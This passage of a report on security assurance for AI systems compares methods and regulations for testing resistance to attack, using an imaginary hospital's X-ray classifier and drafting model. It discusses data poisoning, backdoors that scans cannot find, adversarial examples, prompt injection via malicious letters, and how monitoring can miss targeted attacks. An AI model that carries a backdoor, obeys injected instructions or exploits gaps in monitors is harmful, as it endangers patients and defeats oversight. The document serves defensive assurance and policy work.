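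Provenance records identify an image's source but don't prove that the source was honest, so the vendor should also inspect a sample. Suppose a training set of one million X-rays contains 250 poisoned images, the same number as the poisoned documents Souly and colleagues used in a successful attack on language models. If experts examine 3,000 random images, there is a 47% chance that none of them is poisoned. By the rule of three, a clean sample would show only that fewer than about 1,000 images in the whole set are recognisably bad.

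The vendor can protect the finished model by digitally signing its file, and the hospital can verify the signature before loading it. Poretschkin and colleagues list signatures and checksums as ways to protect training data and model parameters, though a checksum alone won't stop a deliberate attacker. A valid signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone with the vendor's secret key signed it, so a model that already had a backdoor when it was signed would still pass verification.

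A backdoor scan examines the model itself for signs of hidden behaviour. For each label, one common type searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that label to almost any image. If a tiny square is enough for "normal" but "urgent" requires changes across the whole image, the square may be a trigger. Other scans check whether the network's internal responses to training images with the same label fall into two clearly different groups. These methods can miss triggers that are large, vary from image to image or were designed to evade them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, at least for some simple networks, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient scan will find.

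The value of a scan also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scan flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. A flagged model has only about a 15% chance of having a backdoor, so the hospital should investigate before accusing the vendor. A model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of having one. Nobody knows the real percentages for medical models. An attacker who tests a backdoor against the scan before delivery could also make a pass nearly worthless.

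### Monitoring after release

Once the system is in use, the hospital can watch for inputs and outputs that make no sense. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates a pedestrian's speed at 35 km/h, an estimate that a second unit should check. The hospital can also track how many queries each user sends, since extraction and many black-box attacks require large numbers of queries.

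*Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) gives a radiology example in which a hospital required an AUROC of at least 0.85 and validation on, for instance, 500 of its own CT scans. Its measures against doctored images were to monitor for unusual inputs and to retrain and validate the model regularly. The hospital had a numerical target for ordinary accuracy, but neither measure shows how often a doctored image would fool the model. Monitoring for unusual inputs can also miss adversarial examples, because they can look like usual ones.

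Comparing the model's answers with those of radiologists is a more direct check. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes the ACR Assess-AI service, which derives likely diagnoses from radiology reports at many facilities and compares them with the predictions of imaging AI. This could reveal a fault that one hospital would see too rarely to recognise. In the imaginary hospital, however, each report starts as an AI draft. If a radiologist accepts a wrong draft, the report may agree with the classifier's mistake, and the comparison will not detect it.

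Small, targeted attacks are also hard to detect from overall error rates. Suppose the classifier examines 1,000 collapsed lungs a year and normally misses 5% of them. The yearly number of misses would vary between about 36 and 64 by chance alone. An attacker who caused ten extra misses would usually leave the total within that range.

Monitoring is most useful when the hospital has decided in advance what to do about an alarm. Poretschkin and colleagues call for backups of models that keep learning, so that operators can return to the last version at any time. A hospital that suspects poisoning may need an older version, because the last one may already have learned from the poisoned data.

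### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case has a main claim, narrower claims that support it, evidence for each, and arguments that connect them. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation's view that writing one helps expose hidden assumptions. A security assurance case must also define "secure". Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, uses "acceptably secure" and points out that its meaning depends on the context, including regulations and company policies.

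*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim identify the version of the system, its tasks, the conditions of use and the acceptable risk. For the hospital, it could be that, with the current version, fewer than one in 100 attempts by the attackers in the threat model will leave an urgent X-ray unread for more than an hour or put a false statement into a signed report. The supporting claims might be:

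- **The hospital is running an untampered model.** The evidence is the vendor's provenance records, its inspection of sampled images, the signature on the model file and a backdoor scan.
- **An insider rarely gets an urgent X-ray labelled "normal".** The evidence is the adversarial test and, for very small changes, the results of randomized smoothing.
- **A malicious letter can't make the drafting model open other patients' records.** The evidence is a review of the program code that limits the model's privileges, together with injection tests.
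- **A radiologist sees every X-ray within an hour and checks each draft against the image.** The evidence is the time of each reading and a trial with deliberate errors in the drafts.
- **The hospital can detect an attack and recover from it.** The evidence is the monitoring records and a rehearsal of the return to an older model.

Writing down the claims shows which ones the main claim depends on most. For the threat of delay, for example, the insider in the adversarial test described earlier succeeded with 20% of the X-rays, far above the acceptable 1%. The main claim can still hold if the one-hour rule catches at least 95% of the X-rays that the classifier misses, since 5% of 20% is 1%. The case for the AI's security would then depend largely on a staffing rule that has nothing to do with AI.

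This calculation assumes that the rule works equally well at all times. An insider could attack on a night when few radiologists are on duty. If 30% of X-rays wait longer than an hour on such nights, the insider's overall success rate is 6%, and the main claim is false. A good reviewer would look for this sort of connection between an attack and the safeguard meant to catch it.

Several kinds of evidence can also share the same weakness. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. For example, two classifiers trained on the same poisoned images may both ignore the same trigger. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes more generally that different kinds of evidence do not necessarily provide independent support. Poretschkin and colleagues want developers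 to document that complementary safety and detection measures are unlikely to fail together.

Published examples show that engineers can build assurance cases for AI, though most cover accidents rather than attacks. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. It follows AMLAS, a method that links hazards in the whole system to safety requirements for the model and prescribes 34 items, such as requirements and test results. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies the same method to an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. A security case can use the same structure, but evidence from ordinary use can't support claims about an attacker.

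An assurance case for the model alone also can't cover the hospital's working practices. Jia, Verrill, White and colleagues (2025) wrote *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* because the way a hospital uses a system that regulators have already approved can create new dangers. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* finds that cases focused on the AI function don't fully address how clinicians and AI work together. In the imaginary hospital, much of the argument depends on one part of this interaction, the radiologist's check of the draft.

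Mohamad studied how companies handle security cases, without focusing on AI. Security experts at a large car manufacturer found that his method for building them suited their development process. In a study at a large medical device maker, the researchers identified 17 uses for such cases and some changes the method would need. In his review of the literature, he found that published methods lacked ways to check the quality of the cases themselves. In a further study, he found that companies mostly left security evidence to individual teams, without a system for the whole organisation. The main difficulties were organisational rather than technical. An assurance case for the hospital could also become unreliable for organisational reasons if the vendor retrained the model and nobody told the people who maintain the case.

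### Fraunhofer's catalogue and the ESREL framework

Someone still has to decide which evidence to collect. The Fraunhofer catalogue offers detailed guidance, while *AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025), presented at the European Safety and Reliability conference (ESREL), offers a more general framework.

The catalogue, published in German in 2021 and in English in 2023, runs to about 160 pages. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessor first judges how much damage a failure in each area could do, and can skip any area rated "low" except reliability. For the remaining areas, the developer analyses the risks, sets measurable goals, documents the measures taken and argues that the measures meet the goals, which produces something close to an assurance case.

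Shukla and colleagues start from security instead. An organisation describes the system and its requirements, defines which parts to evaluate, collects evidence through tests and audits, and assigns a level of assurance from basic to high. It then repeats the process as the system and the threats change. The team matches these elements to the four functions of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk: govern, map, measure and manage. This could help organisations that already use the framework see where security evidence belongs.

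The catalogue is much more useful for planning a test. For example, it requires the developer to describe the test data, explain how they relate to a realistic disturbance and report the results against the target. The ESREL paper lists adversarial testing among its methods but doesn't explain how to do it. It also proposes metrics for security requirements, ethical requirements, and threats and vulnerabilities, but gives no formula for calculating or combining them. Two assessors could therefore give the same hospital different assurance levels. The name of the lowest level, "basic assurance", is misleading because the level applies when significant risks remain unaddressed.

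The catalogue has its own drawbacks for security. It covers adversarial examples mainly under reliability, poisoning under safety and security, and the disclosure of sensitive information under data protection. An attack with several steps, such as copying a model in order to practise evasion, could therefore fall between assessors who each handle one part, although the final assessment across all the parts is supposed to address such connections. The catalogue also describes adversarial examples as especially relevant to systems with a publicly accessible interface, so a hasty assessor might underestimate the threat from a hospital insider. The original predates the widespread use of language models, and its example of a manipulated chatbot is Tay, which learned from its users, rather than an assistant that follows instructions in a malicious document. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that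 their list of risks is incomplete and that assessors must add others, which would now include prompt injection.

Neither framework sets a general pass mark. The catalogue omits one deliberately, because a threshold suitable for one system could be too lax or too strict for another. There is little evidence about how well either framework works. A former state minister writes in the catalogue's foreword that Fraunhofer's scientists had used it successfully in first pilot assessments with companies, but this is a supporter's judgement, not a measured result. Shukla and colleagues state that their framework is conceptual and still needs validation in real systems. Having two teams assess copies of the same system, some with known weaknesses, would show whether either framework helps assessors find them.

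### The methods compared

| Method | Attacks addressed | Evidence produced | Remaining gap | When to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Evasion, prompt injection, extraction and others in the threat model | Success rates and examples of attacks that worked | Attacks the testers didn't try | After changes to the model, its defences or its use, and when new attacks appear |
| Randomized smoothing | Evasion through small changes to pixel values | A distance within which the answer can't change, with stated confidence | Larger changes, answers that were already wrong, and most other attacks | For each new image, with a new accuracy test after retraining |
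| Provenance records and inspection of samples | Data poisoning | The source of each item and a limit on the share of recognisably bad ones | Dishonest sources and poison that looks normal | For each new batch of data |
| Signed models | Tampering with the model file after signing | Proof that the file matches the one the vendor signed | Poisoning and backdoors from before signing | At delivery and whenever the system loads the model |
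| Backdoor scans | Backdoors of the types the scan can recognise | Possible triggers and suspicious groups of training data | Backdoors designed to escape the scan | For each new or retrained model |
| Monitoring | Attacks that change inputs, outputs or error rates noticeably | Alarms and trends from real use | Rare, targeted attacks | Continuously, with new alarm limits after updates |
| Assurance case | All attacks in the threat model | An argument that outsiders can check | False assumptions and evidence with shared weaknesses | When the system, its use, the threats or the evidence change |

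## The security evidence regulators require in medicine, transport and critical infrastructure

A vendor with a limited budget will usually start with the evidence its regulator requires. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act creates a legal duty to address attacks on AI, but that duty had not yet taken effect in late 2026, and the article sets no test or pass mark. The rules for cars and aircraft require evidence about cybersecurity in general and mostly leave manufacturers to identify possible attacks on an AI model.

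### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the maker has to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

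- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, which the article defines as inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Prompt injection isn't on the list. It probably counts as an input designed to make the model make a mistake, but a vendor could argue that a model following an instruction in a letter is working as intended.

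The article doesn't specify how many attacks a tester must try, what the attacker should know or how often an attack may succeed. The imaginary hospital's vendor could try 300 altered X-rays or 30,000, with or without access to the model's parameters, and call the test appropriate. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but the article names only accuracy and robustness as things to measure. Makers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to state there the level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested, but it doesn't prescribe a unit.

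Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "robustness" for resistance to errors and faults and covers attacks in a separate paragraph, whereas machine learning researchers use the word for both. A vendor that tested its classifier only on blurred or noisy scans could therefore truthfully report that it had tested robustness, without having tested the system against attacks. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect the legal terms with the research.

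### Which systems are high-risk, and who checks them

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk in two cases, according to Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, which reports on a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess under existing product-safety law. The second is when the system has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure.

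The hospital's X-ray classifier takes the first route. EU law treats software that informs a diagnosis as a medical device and nearly always requires a notified body to examine it. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

The drafting model is harder to classify. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term no longer covers AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience, but it still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor could present the drafting model as a way to save typing, while a regulator could reply that a draft that omits the collapsed lung endangers the patient. The classification also depends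 heavily on whether the model is itself a medical device, which depends largely on the vendor's stated purpose.

The Omnibus confirms that the ordinary conformity assessment for medical devices includes the AI requirements, including Article 15. The notified body also examines the vendor's quality management. The EU has therefore not created a separate assessor or certificate for AI security in these devices.

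Notified bodies for medical devices can assess the AI requirements under their existing status if their independence and competence have been checked, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. Their applications must use a list of codes to state which technologies they can assess. The hospital's vendor would look for a body with the codes for medical devices, for systems that process images and, for the drafting model, for generative AI. The list has a code for emerging technologies such as AI agents but none for security. A body could therefore have every relevant code without employing anyone who has designed an adaptive attack, unless the authority that designates it asks about that experience.

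Makers of AI for critical infrastructure check their own systems. Annex III covers, for example, AI safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The Omnibus notes that the codes for Annex III currently concern only biometric systems, such as face recognition, because the other listed uses don't involve a notified body. A company that sells AI to a power network would therefore judge for itself whether its protection against poisoning was appropriate.

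Some product laws, such as the one for radio equipment, let makers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission has accepted as a way to meet a legal requirement. If the product contains AI, the maker can still do this only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

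Article 15 doesn't apply directly to AI in cars, aircraft or trains. Sector laws for this group of products are supposed to adopt corresponding requirements later. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. The Commission has to supplement the machinery rules with AI requirements that reflect those of the AI Act and apply by August 2, 2028.

### The dates, and the systems that escape them

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, including the hospital's classifier. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause, since other parts of the Act are already in force. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and to countries that were slow to set up the authorities and assessment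 bodies.

A system already on the market on the date the requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before that date, the exemption covers the whole model range. A vendor that sells its first classifier in July 2028 can therefore go on selling identical copies for years, and a hospital that buys one in 2031 will get a system that nobody has assessed against Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, which may help public hospitals.

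The exemption could discourage vendors from improving security. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining a model, or adding a second one to screen for altered images, counts as a significant change of design. A vendor that fears a full assessment might put off both. Once a system is inside the regime, the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, that term excludes changes that the vendor planned and the first assessment covered. The hospital's vendor could therefore include its yearly retraining in the first assessment and avoid a new one each time, even though each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data.

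The Commission could still change what the vendor has to show. By August 2, 2027, it must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements, including Article 15, because a sector's own law gives equal protection. By August 1, 2027, it must also publish guidelines on combining the Act's risk and quality management with what companies already do for their sector.

Article 15 may stop applying directly to medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would simplify the device rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws, putting medical devices in the same position as cars. The Omnibus, adopted seven months later, keeps them among the products that the Act covers directly.

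The Act reaches further back along the supply chain than most security rules. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's maker, and the Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. Free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. The hospital's vendor would have a legal basis for asking the developer of its foundation model about training data and earlier attack tests, instead of trusting it blindly as many of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees said they had to. But the developer may not answer honestly, and written terms won't expose a backdoor that the supplier wants to hide.

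### The unfinished standard, prEN 18282

A harmonised standard could supply the tests that Article 15 lacks. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting one, prEN 18282. DIN, the German standards institute, took comments on the draft from May 15 to July 15, 2026 (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an official list from Luxembourg, still showed it as under development that July.

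The Commission set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards for high-risk AI, then moved it to August 2025, and Politis reports that the standards organisations missed both. One harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, while the rest remained in development. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), dated December 2, identifies the published standard as EN 18286, which covers quality management under Article 17. A vendor that follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the law's quality management requirements. That presumption does not cover resistance to attacks, so a vendor could follow the standard fully and still sell a classifier that a small change to an X-ray can fool.

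The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers only AI-specific security and leaves servers, networks and passwords to other standards. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five items in Article 15. It also fills the most obvious gap in the article's list, with a section on generative models and separate definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection. That section is about a page long, compared with roughly two pages for data poisoning.

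Some of the draft's definitions differ from common usage. An adversarial example must involve a small change to an input, which would exclude replacing an X-ray with another patient's. The draft's definition of model evasion is broad enough to include that substitution, but a tester who read only the first definition could miss it. Data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a model looks up while in use, which many researchers would class as prompt injection or an attack on the surrounding database.

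The testing chapter is closer to what a quality team needs than anything in the Act. It covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, attacks on confidentiality, the exploitation of models, and red teaming. The part on adversarial testing has separate headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing the test, and stating what the attacker knows. Another heading covers when in a system's life testing is due, which matters for a vendor that retrains its models.

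The draft's section on acceptance criteria fills less than a page, which is too short to set separate pass marks for X-ray classifiers, water pumps and face recognition. The draft is meant to give objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate, but it also says that the right level of security depends on a system's purpose and surroundings and that nobody can eliminate the risks. Vendors may replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure if they justify the change in their documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences differ so much between images and text, but it leaves the assessor to decide whether a 5% attack success rate is low enough.

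The final version of prEN 18282 may be published before the drafters have dealt with criticism. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure to speed up the delayed AI standards. If the consultation on a draft has a positive result, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. A flaw that a tester reported in prEN 18282 might then remain in the published standard. The Commission could still refuse a weak standard, because it has to review each one before makers get any presumption of compliance from it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

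Vendors don't have to follow a harmonised standard. Without one, the hospital's vendor would have to persuade its notified body with its own evidence, such as the assurance case described earlier. The law requires technical documentation that shows compliance clearly, but notified bodies must accept a simplified form from small and medium-sized companies and from slightly larger ones. A small company with one X-ray product could use that form and may then describe its attack tests in less detail.

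### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general security law for products with digital elements, from routers to industrial software. According to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026, and the whole law applies from December 11, 2027. The later date is nine days after the AI requirements for critical infrastructure begin. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that this standard came out on November 18, 2026.

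The Omnibus repeats in the AI Act a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers it. The maker of an AI controller for a power grid could therefore deal with passwords, updates and adversarial inputs in one file. A general security assessor might examine the passwords and updates thoroughly but accept a single sentence about adversarial inputs. The law doesn't permit that, because the declaration has to show the level of protection that Article 15 requires, but the article doesn't define that level.

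The hospital's vendor cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. These devices have their own security requirements, which call for protection against unauthorised access but do not list attacks on models. Because of the exclusion, the public will also learn little about attacks on medical AI from the new reports of exploited vulnerabilities.

### Medical devices in the United States

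The documents in the rest of this section differ in legal force, and several were published as drafts. Each description applies to the edition whose date is given, so a vendor would have to check for a later one.

In the United States, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new submissions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for connected medical devices since March 2023. The maker must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, provide updates, give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. The section doesn't mention machine learning. The component list would show which software libraries a vendor used, but not necessarily which images it used to train a model.

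The June 2025 edition of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that device makers submit a threat model, a security risk assessment and the results of several kinds of test, including penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device. The penetration test report should describe the testers' independence and expertise. Makers can depart from these recommendations, but they then have to satisfy the reviewers in some other way.

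The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers threats such as data poisoning, evasion, data leakage, model theft and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). It also lists overfitting, bias and declining performance, because an attacker could cause them deliberately. The agency asks makers to show how they address such risks and to test accordingly, but the draft does not specify how many attacks to test or a maximum success rate.

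The FDA is more specific than the EU about updates. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan describing what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what result it will accept. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. The hospital's vendor could include a fixed set of attack tests in its plan and promise not to release a retrained classifier that does worse on them. Such a plan doesn't inherently have to include attack tests, so a maker could conceivably propose testing only accuracy.

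### Vehicles

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and an approval for each vehicle type. A government approval authority, or a technical service working for it, examines both. The manufacturer must assess the risks, test its security measures "sufficiently" before approval and report on its monitoring at least once a year.

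An annex to the regulation lists threats such as compromised servers, false messages to the vehicle and abuse of the update process, but not adversarial examples or poisoned training data. The manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk, so an authority could ask about stickers on stop signs like those that Wang and colleagues tested. The manufacturer might answer that a sticker is not a cyberattack, since nobody has touched the car's electronics, and the regulation does not settle the question.

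Two voluntary standards cover parts of the problem. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, describes how to analyse threats throughout a vehicle's life and requires a cybersecurity case, an assurance case for the vehicle's security. Manufacturers commonly use it to prepare for Regulation 155, but it contains little specific to trained models. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers the safety of AI in vehicles and requires an assurance argument for the AI, but it focuses mainly on errors that occur without an attack. A manufacturer that uses both still has to connect them, or its security and AI teams may each assume the other is handling attacks on the sign classifier.

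### Aviation

Aircraft makers can't put a new system into service without approval from an authority, which in Europe is generally the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EU rules, which have applied in full since February 2026, also require aviation organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety. These rules don't mention AI, but they are broad enough to cover it.

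EASA expects applicants to identify the security risks that AI adds, including attacks on data and models, and to show how they have reduced them, according to the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning from March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, not fully autonomous ones. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Neither document sets a maximum acceptable success rate for attacks on a runway detector.

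The Omnibus amended seven articles of the EU's aviation law so that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components. "Take into account" is weaker than the wording for machinery, where the new rules must reflect the requirements. Aviation authorities may still demand stricter evidence, since they already examine software in great detail, but the AI Act doesn't guarantee it.

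### Critical infrastructure

The NIS2 Directive requires operators of power, water and transport networks in the EU to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to report serious incidents. It doesn't list attacks on AI. From December 2, 2027, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will apply to the makers of AI safety components that these operators buy. The makers will then have most of the responsibility for AI-specific security, while operators will keep their general security duties under NIS2.

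According to Help Net Security, an assessment by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 43% of the surveyed companies that manage IT services for others had run no cybersecurity assessment in a year, and 45% took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. In the same survey, 37% of organisations called supply-chain security the hardest NIS2 requirement to meet. National policy looks much better on paper, with countries scoring an average of 89.91 out of 100 for supply-chain practices. The IT service companies do not make AI components, but their record is a reason to be careful with self-assessment. ENISA wants countries to make infrastructure operators attest to basic security measures in yearly audits, and to have clear procedures for incidents that AI accelerates. These proposals do not single out attacks on the operators' own models.

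The most specific official advice for critical infrastructure is voluntary. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology. They warn that attackers may manipulate data and models, and advise operators to test AI before using it on live equipment, keep people in charge of safety decisions and make sure the plant can run without the AI. These precautions protect against the consequences of a fooled model even when nobody knows how to stop the attack, but they do not measure how easily the model can be fooled.

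### General baselines

The UK government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles for developers and operators in any sector. It lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Under the code, developers should test every system before release, preferably with skilled independent testers, and should treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. The code is voluntary, but its standard for updates may be stricter than the one a binding EU law sets for the hospital's vendor.

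ETSI, a third European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, published in January 2026. This standard is separate from prEN 18282, although both are European and cover AI security, including poisoning. EN 304 223 is a baseline for all kinds of AI, and following it gives a vendor no legal presumption of compliance with Article 15.

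NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) adds AI to a general framework that many organisations already use to manage cybersecurity. It helps an organisation decide which security outcomes to prioritise. A hospital could use it to notice that it has no inventory of its models, but would need other documents to design an attack on them.

### The requirements side by side

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | AI-specific attacks named | Evidence required | Who checks | After an update |
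|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, medical devices | Yes, from August 2, 2028 | Poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks, model flaws | Technical documentation and quality management | Notified body | New assessment if the change is substantial and unplanned |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Yes, from December 2, 2027 | The same | The same | The maker | The same, by the maker |
| FDA rules and guidance | The law is, the guidance isn't | Poisoning, evasion, model theft and inversion, data leakage | Threat model, risk assessment, security tests, component list | FDA | New submission for significant changes outside an authorised plan |
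| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, where countries apply it | None | Management system, risk assessment, tests | Approval authority or technical service | Authority decides whether the approval still holds |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Few or none | Cybersecurity case and AI safety argument | The maker, or an assessor it hires | Review of the affected parts |
| EASA concept paper | No | Attacks on data and models | Assessment of the security risks that AI adds | EASA, during approval | Depends on the effect of the change on safety |
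| Principles for operational technology | No | Manipulation of data and models | Tests before use, human control, a fallback | The operator | Continued monitoring and testing |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | No | Poisoning, indirect prompt injection and others | Security tests before release | The developer, preferably with independent testers | New tests after a major update |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | No | Poisoning and others | Comparison with a list of security outcomes | The organisation itself | Part of continuing risk management |

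None of these documents sets a maximum attack success rate. Suppose two vendors each submit a classifier that an insider can fool on 20% of X-rays within 50 attempts. One notified body may accept this result because a radiologist sees every image within an hour, and another may reject it. Both bodies could defend their decision under Article 15. A third vendor might attack its classifier only with random noise, report an attack success rate of zero and appear to have the safest product.

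A rule can set the conditions of a test without setting a single pass mark for all systems. Such a pass mark would be a poor remedy, as Poretschkin and colleagues recognised when they left one out of the Fraunhofer catalogue. The rule could instead require every maker of X-ray classifiers to state the attacker's access and number of attempts, include adaptive attacks and publish the result. The testing chapter of prEN 18282 has headings for most of this.

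## Proposals for a separate assurance regime and for tests within existing ones

Regulators have largely left manufacturers to decide how to test AI for resistance to attack, and experts and industry groups disagree about whether that should change. Some think conventional security and risk management are enough. Others want the bodies that already assess a sector's products to add AI-specific tests, or want separate assessors or certificates for AI systems. Many of those making these proposals sell AI products or assessments of them.

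### Three positions and who holds them

Raff, Benaroch and Farris come closest to saying that conventional measures are enough, because criminals usually have an easier option than fooling a model. On this view, the imaginary hospital doesn't need separate tests, staff, assessors or certificates, and should spend its money on passwords, backups and a second look at doubtful X-rays. But Raff and colleagues expect attackers to turn to models eventually, so their advice may not hold for a device that a hospital will use for ten years.

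Device makers generally want AI assessed within the existing system. Olbrechts (2026), writing for the trade association MedTech Europe in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, argues that the risk to a patient is inseparable from the device, so the notified bodies that examine medical devices should also assess the AI in them. He accepts the AI Act's requirements, including robustness, and supports AI-specific criteria for choosing notified bodies. This position allows separate tests and specially trained staff, but not a new assessor or certificate.

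Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in detail in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent specialists should audit the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They say that outsiders can't judge these companies from public information, and that companies shouldn't be "checking their own homework". The specialists would need their own accreditation, which a supervisory body could withdraw. The proposal also includes separate tests and staff. For each audit, the specialists would state a level of assurance, which comes close to a separate certificate.

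### What the recommendations are based on

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts what would most improve AI security. They interviewed five people, drew up a list of 60 possible projects, and invited 14 experts from industry, government and civil society to a workshop to add to the list and score the projects. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Specifications for rigorous red teaming ranked second in cost-effectiveness.

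The scoring gave a few enthusiastic experts a lot of influence. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If ten experts all rate a project 4, it averages 10. If three of them rate it 5 instead, the average rises to 37. The order of the projects is therefore a rough guide to their importance at best.

The detailed arguments for audits came from individual specialists, who wrote them after the workshop. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and security audits. The paper discloses this conflict of interest and reports that independent reviewers, who knew about it, checked whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

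Regulators, certification bodies, hired auditors or the companies themselves could use the protocols from Gekker and colleagues, with additional criteria for sectors such as health care, so they don't require a new kind of assessor. Gekker and colleagues also call for research into whether different assessors reach the same result and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. Until somebody does that research, the case for compulsory audits rests on expert judgement and comparisons with other industries.

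Brundage and colleagues rely on such comparisons and on a review of current AI assessments. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors today therefore couldn't assure the hospital that a dishonest developer had not hidden a backdoor. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI, and contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

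Eticas, which audits AI systems, bases its proposals on its work with more than fifty systems in twelve sectors. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) separates attacks from unintentional failures because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines". It uses "quality assurance" more narrowly than this report usually does, since the term here includes security testing. The distinction is a good reason to employ people with different training, but it doesn't require two organisations, and Eticas itself covers both categories in one taxonomy.

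The categories also overlap. The taxonomy's main worked example, which tests whether a model reveals email addresses from its input, is classed under privacy rather than security, even though it puts increasing pressure on the model. An early version of GPT-4 revealed no addresses when simply asked, 51% after seeing one example of a model doing so, and 84% after three. The average is 45%, but Eticas grades the system on its worst result, which makes more sense when an attacker can choose the conditions.

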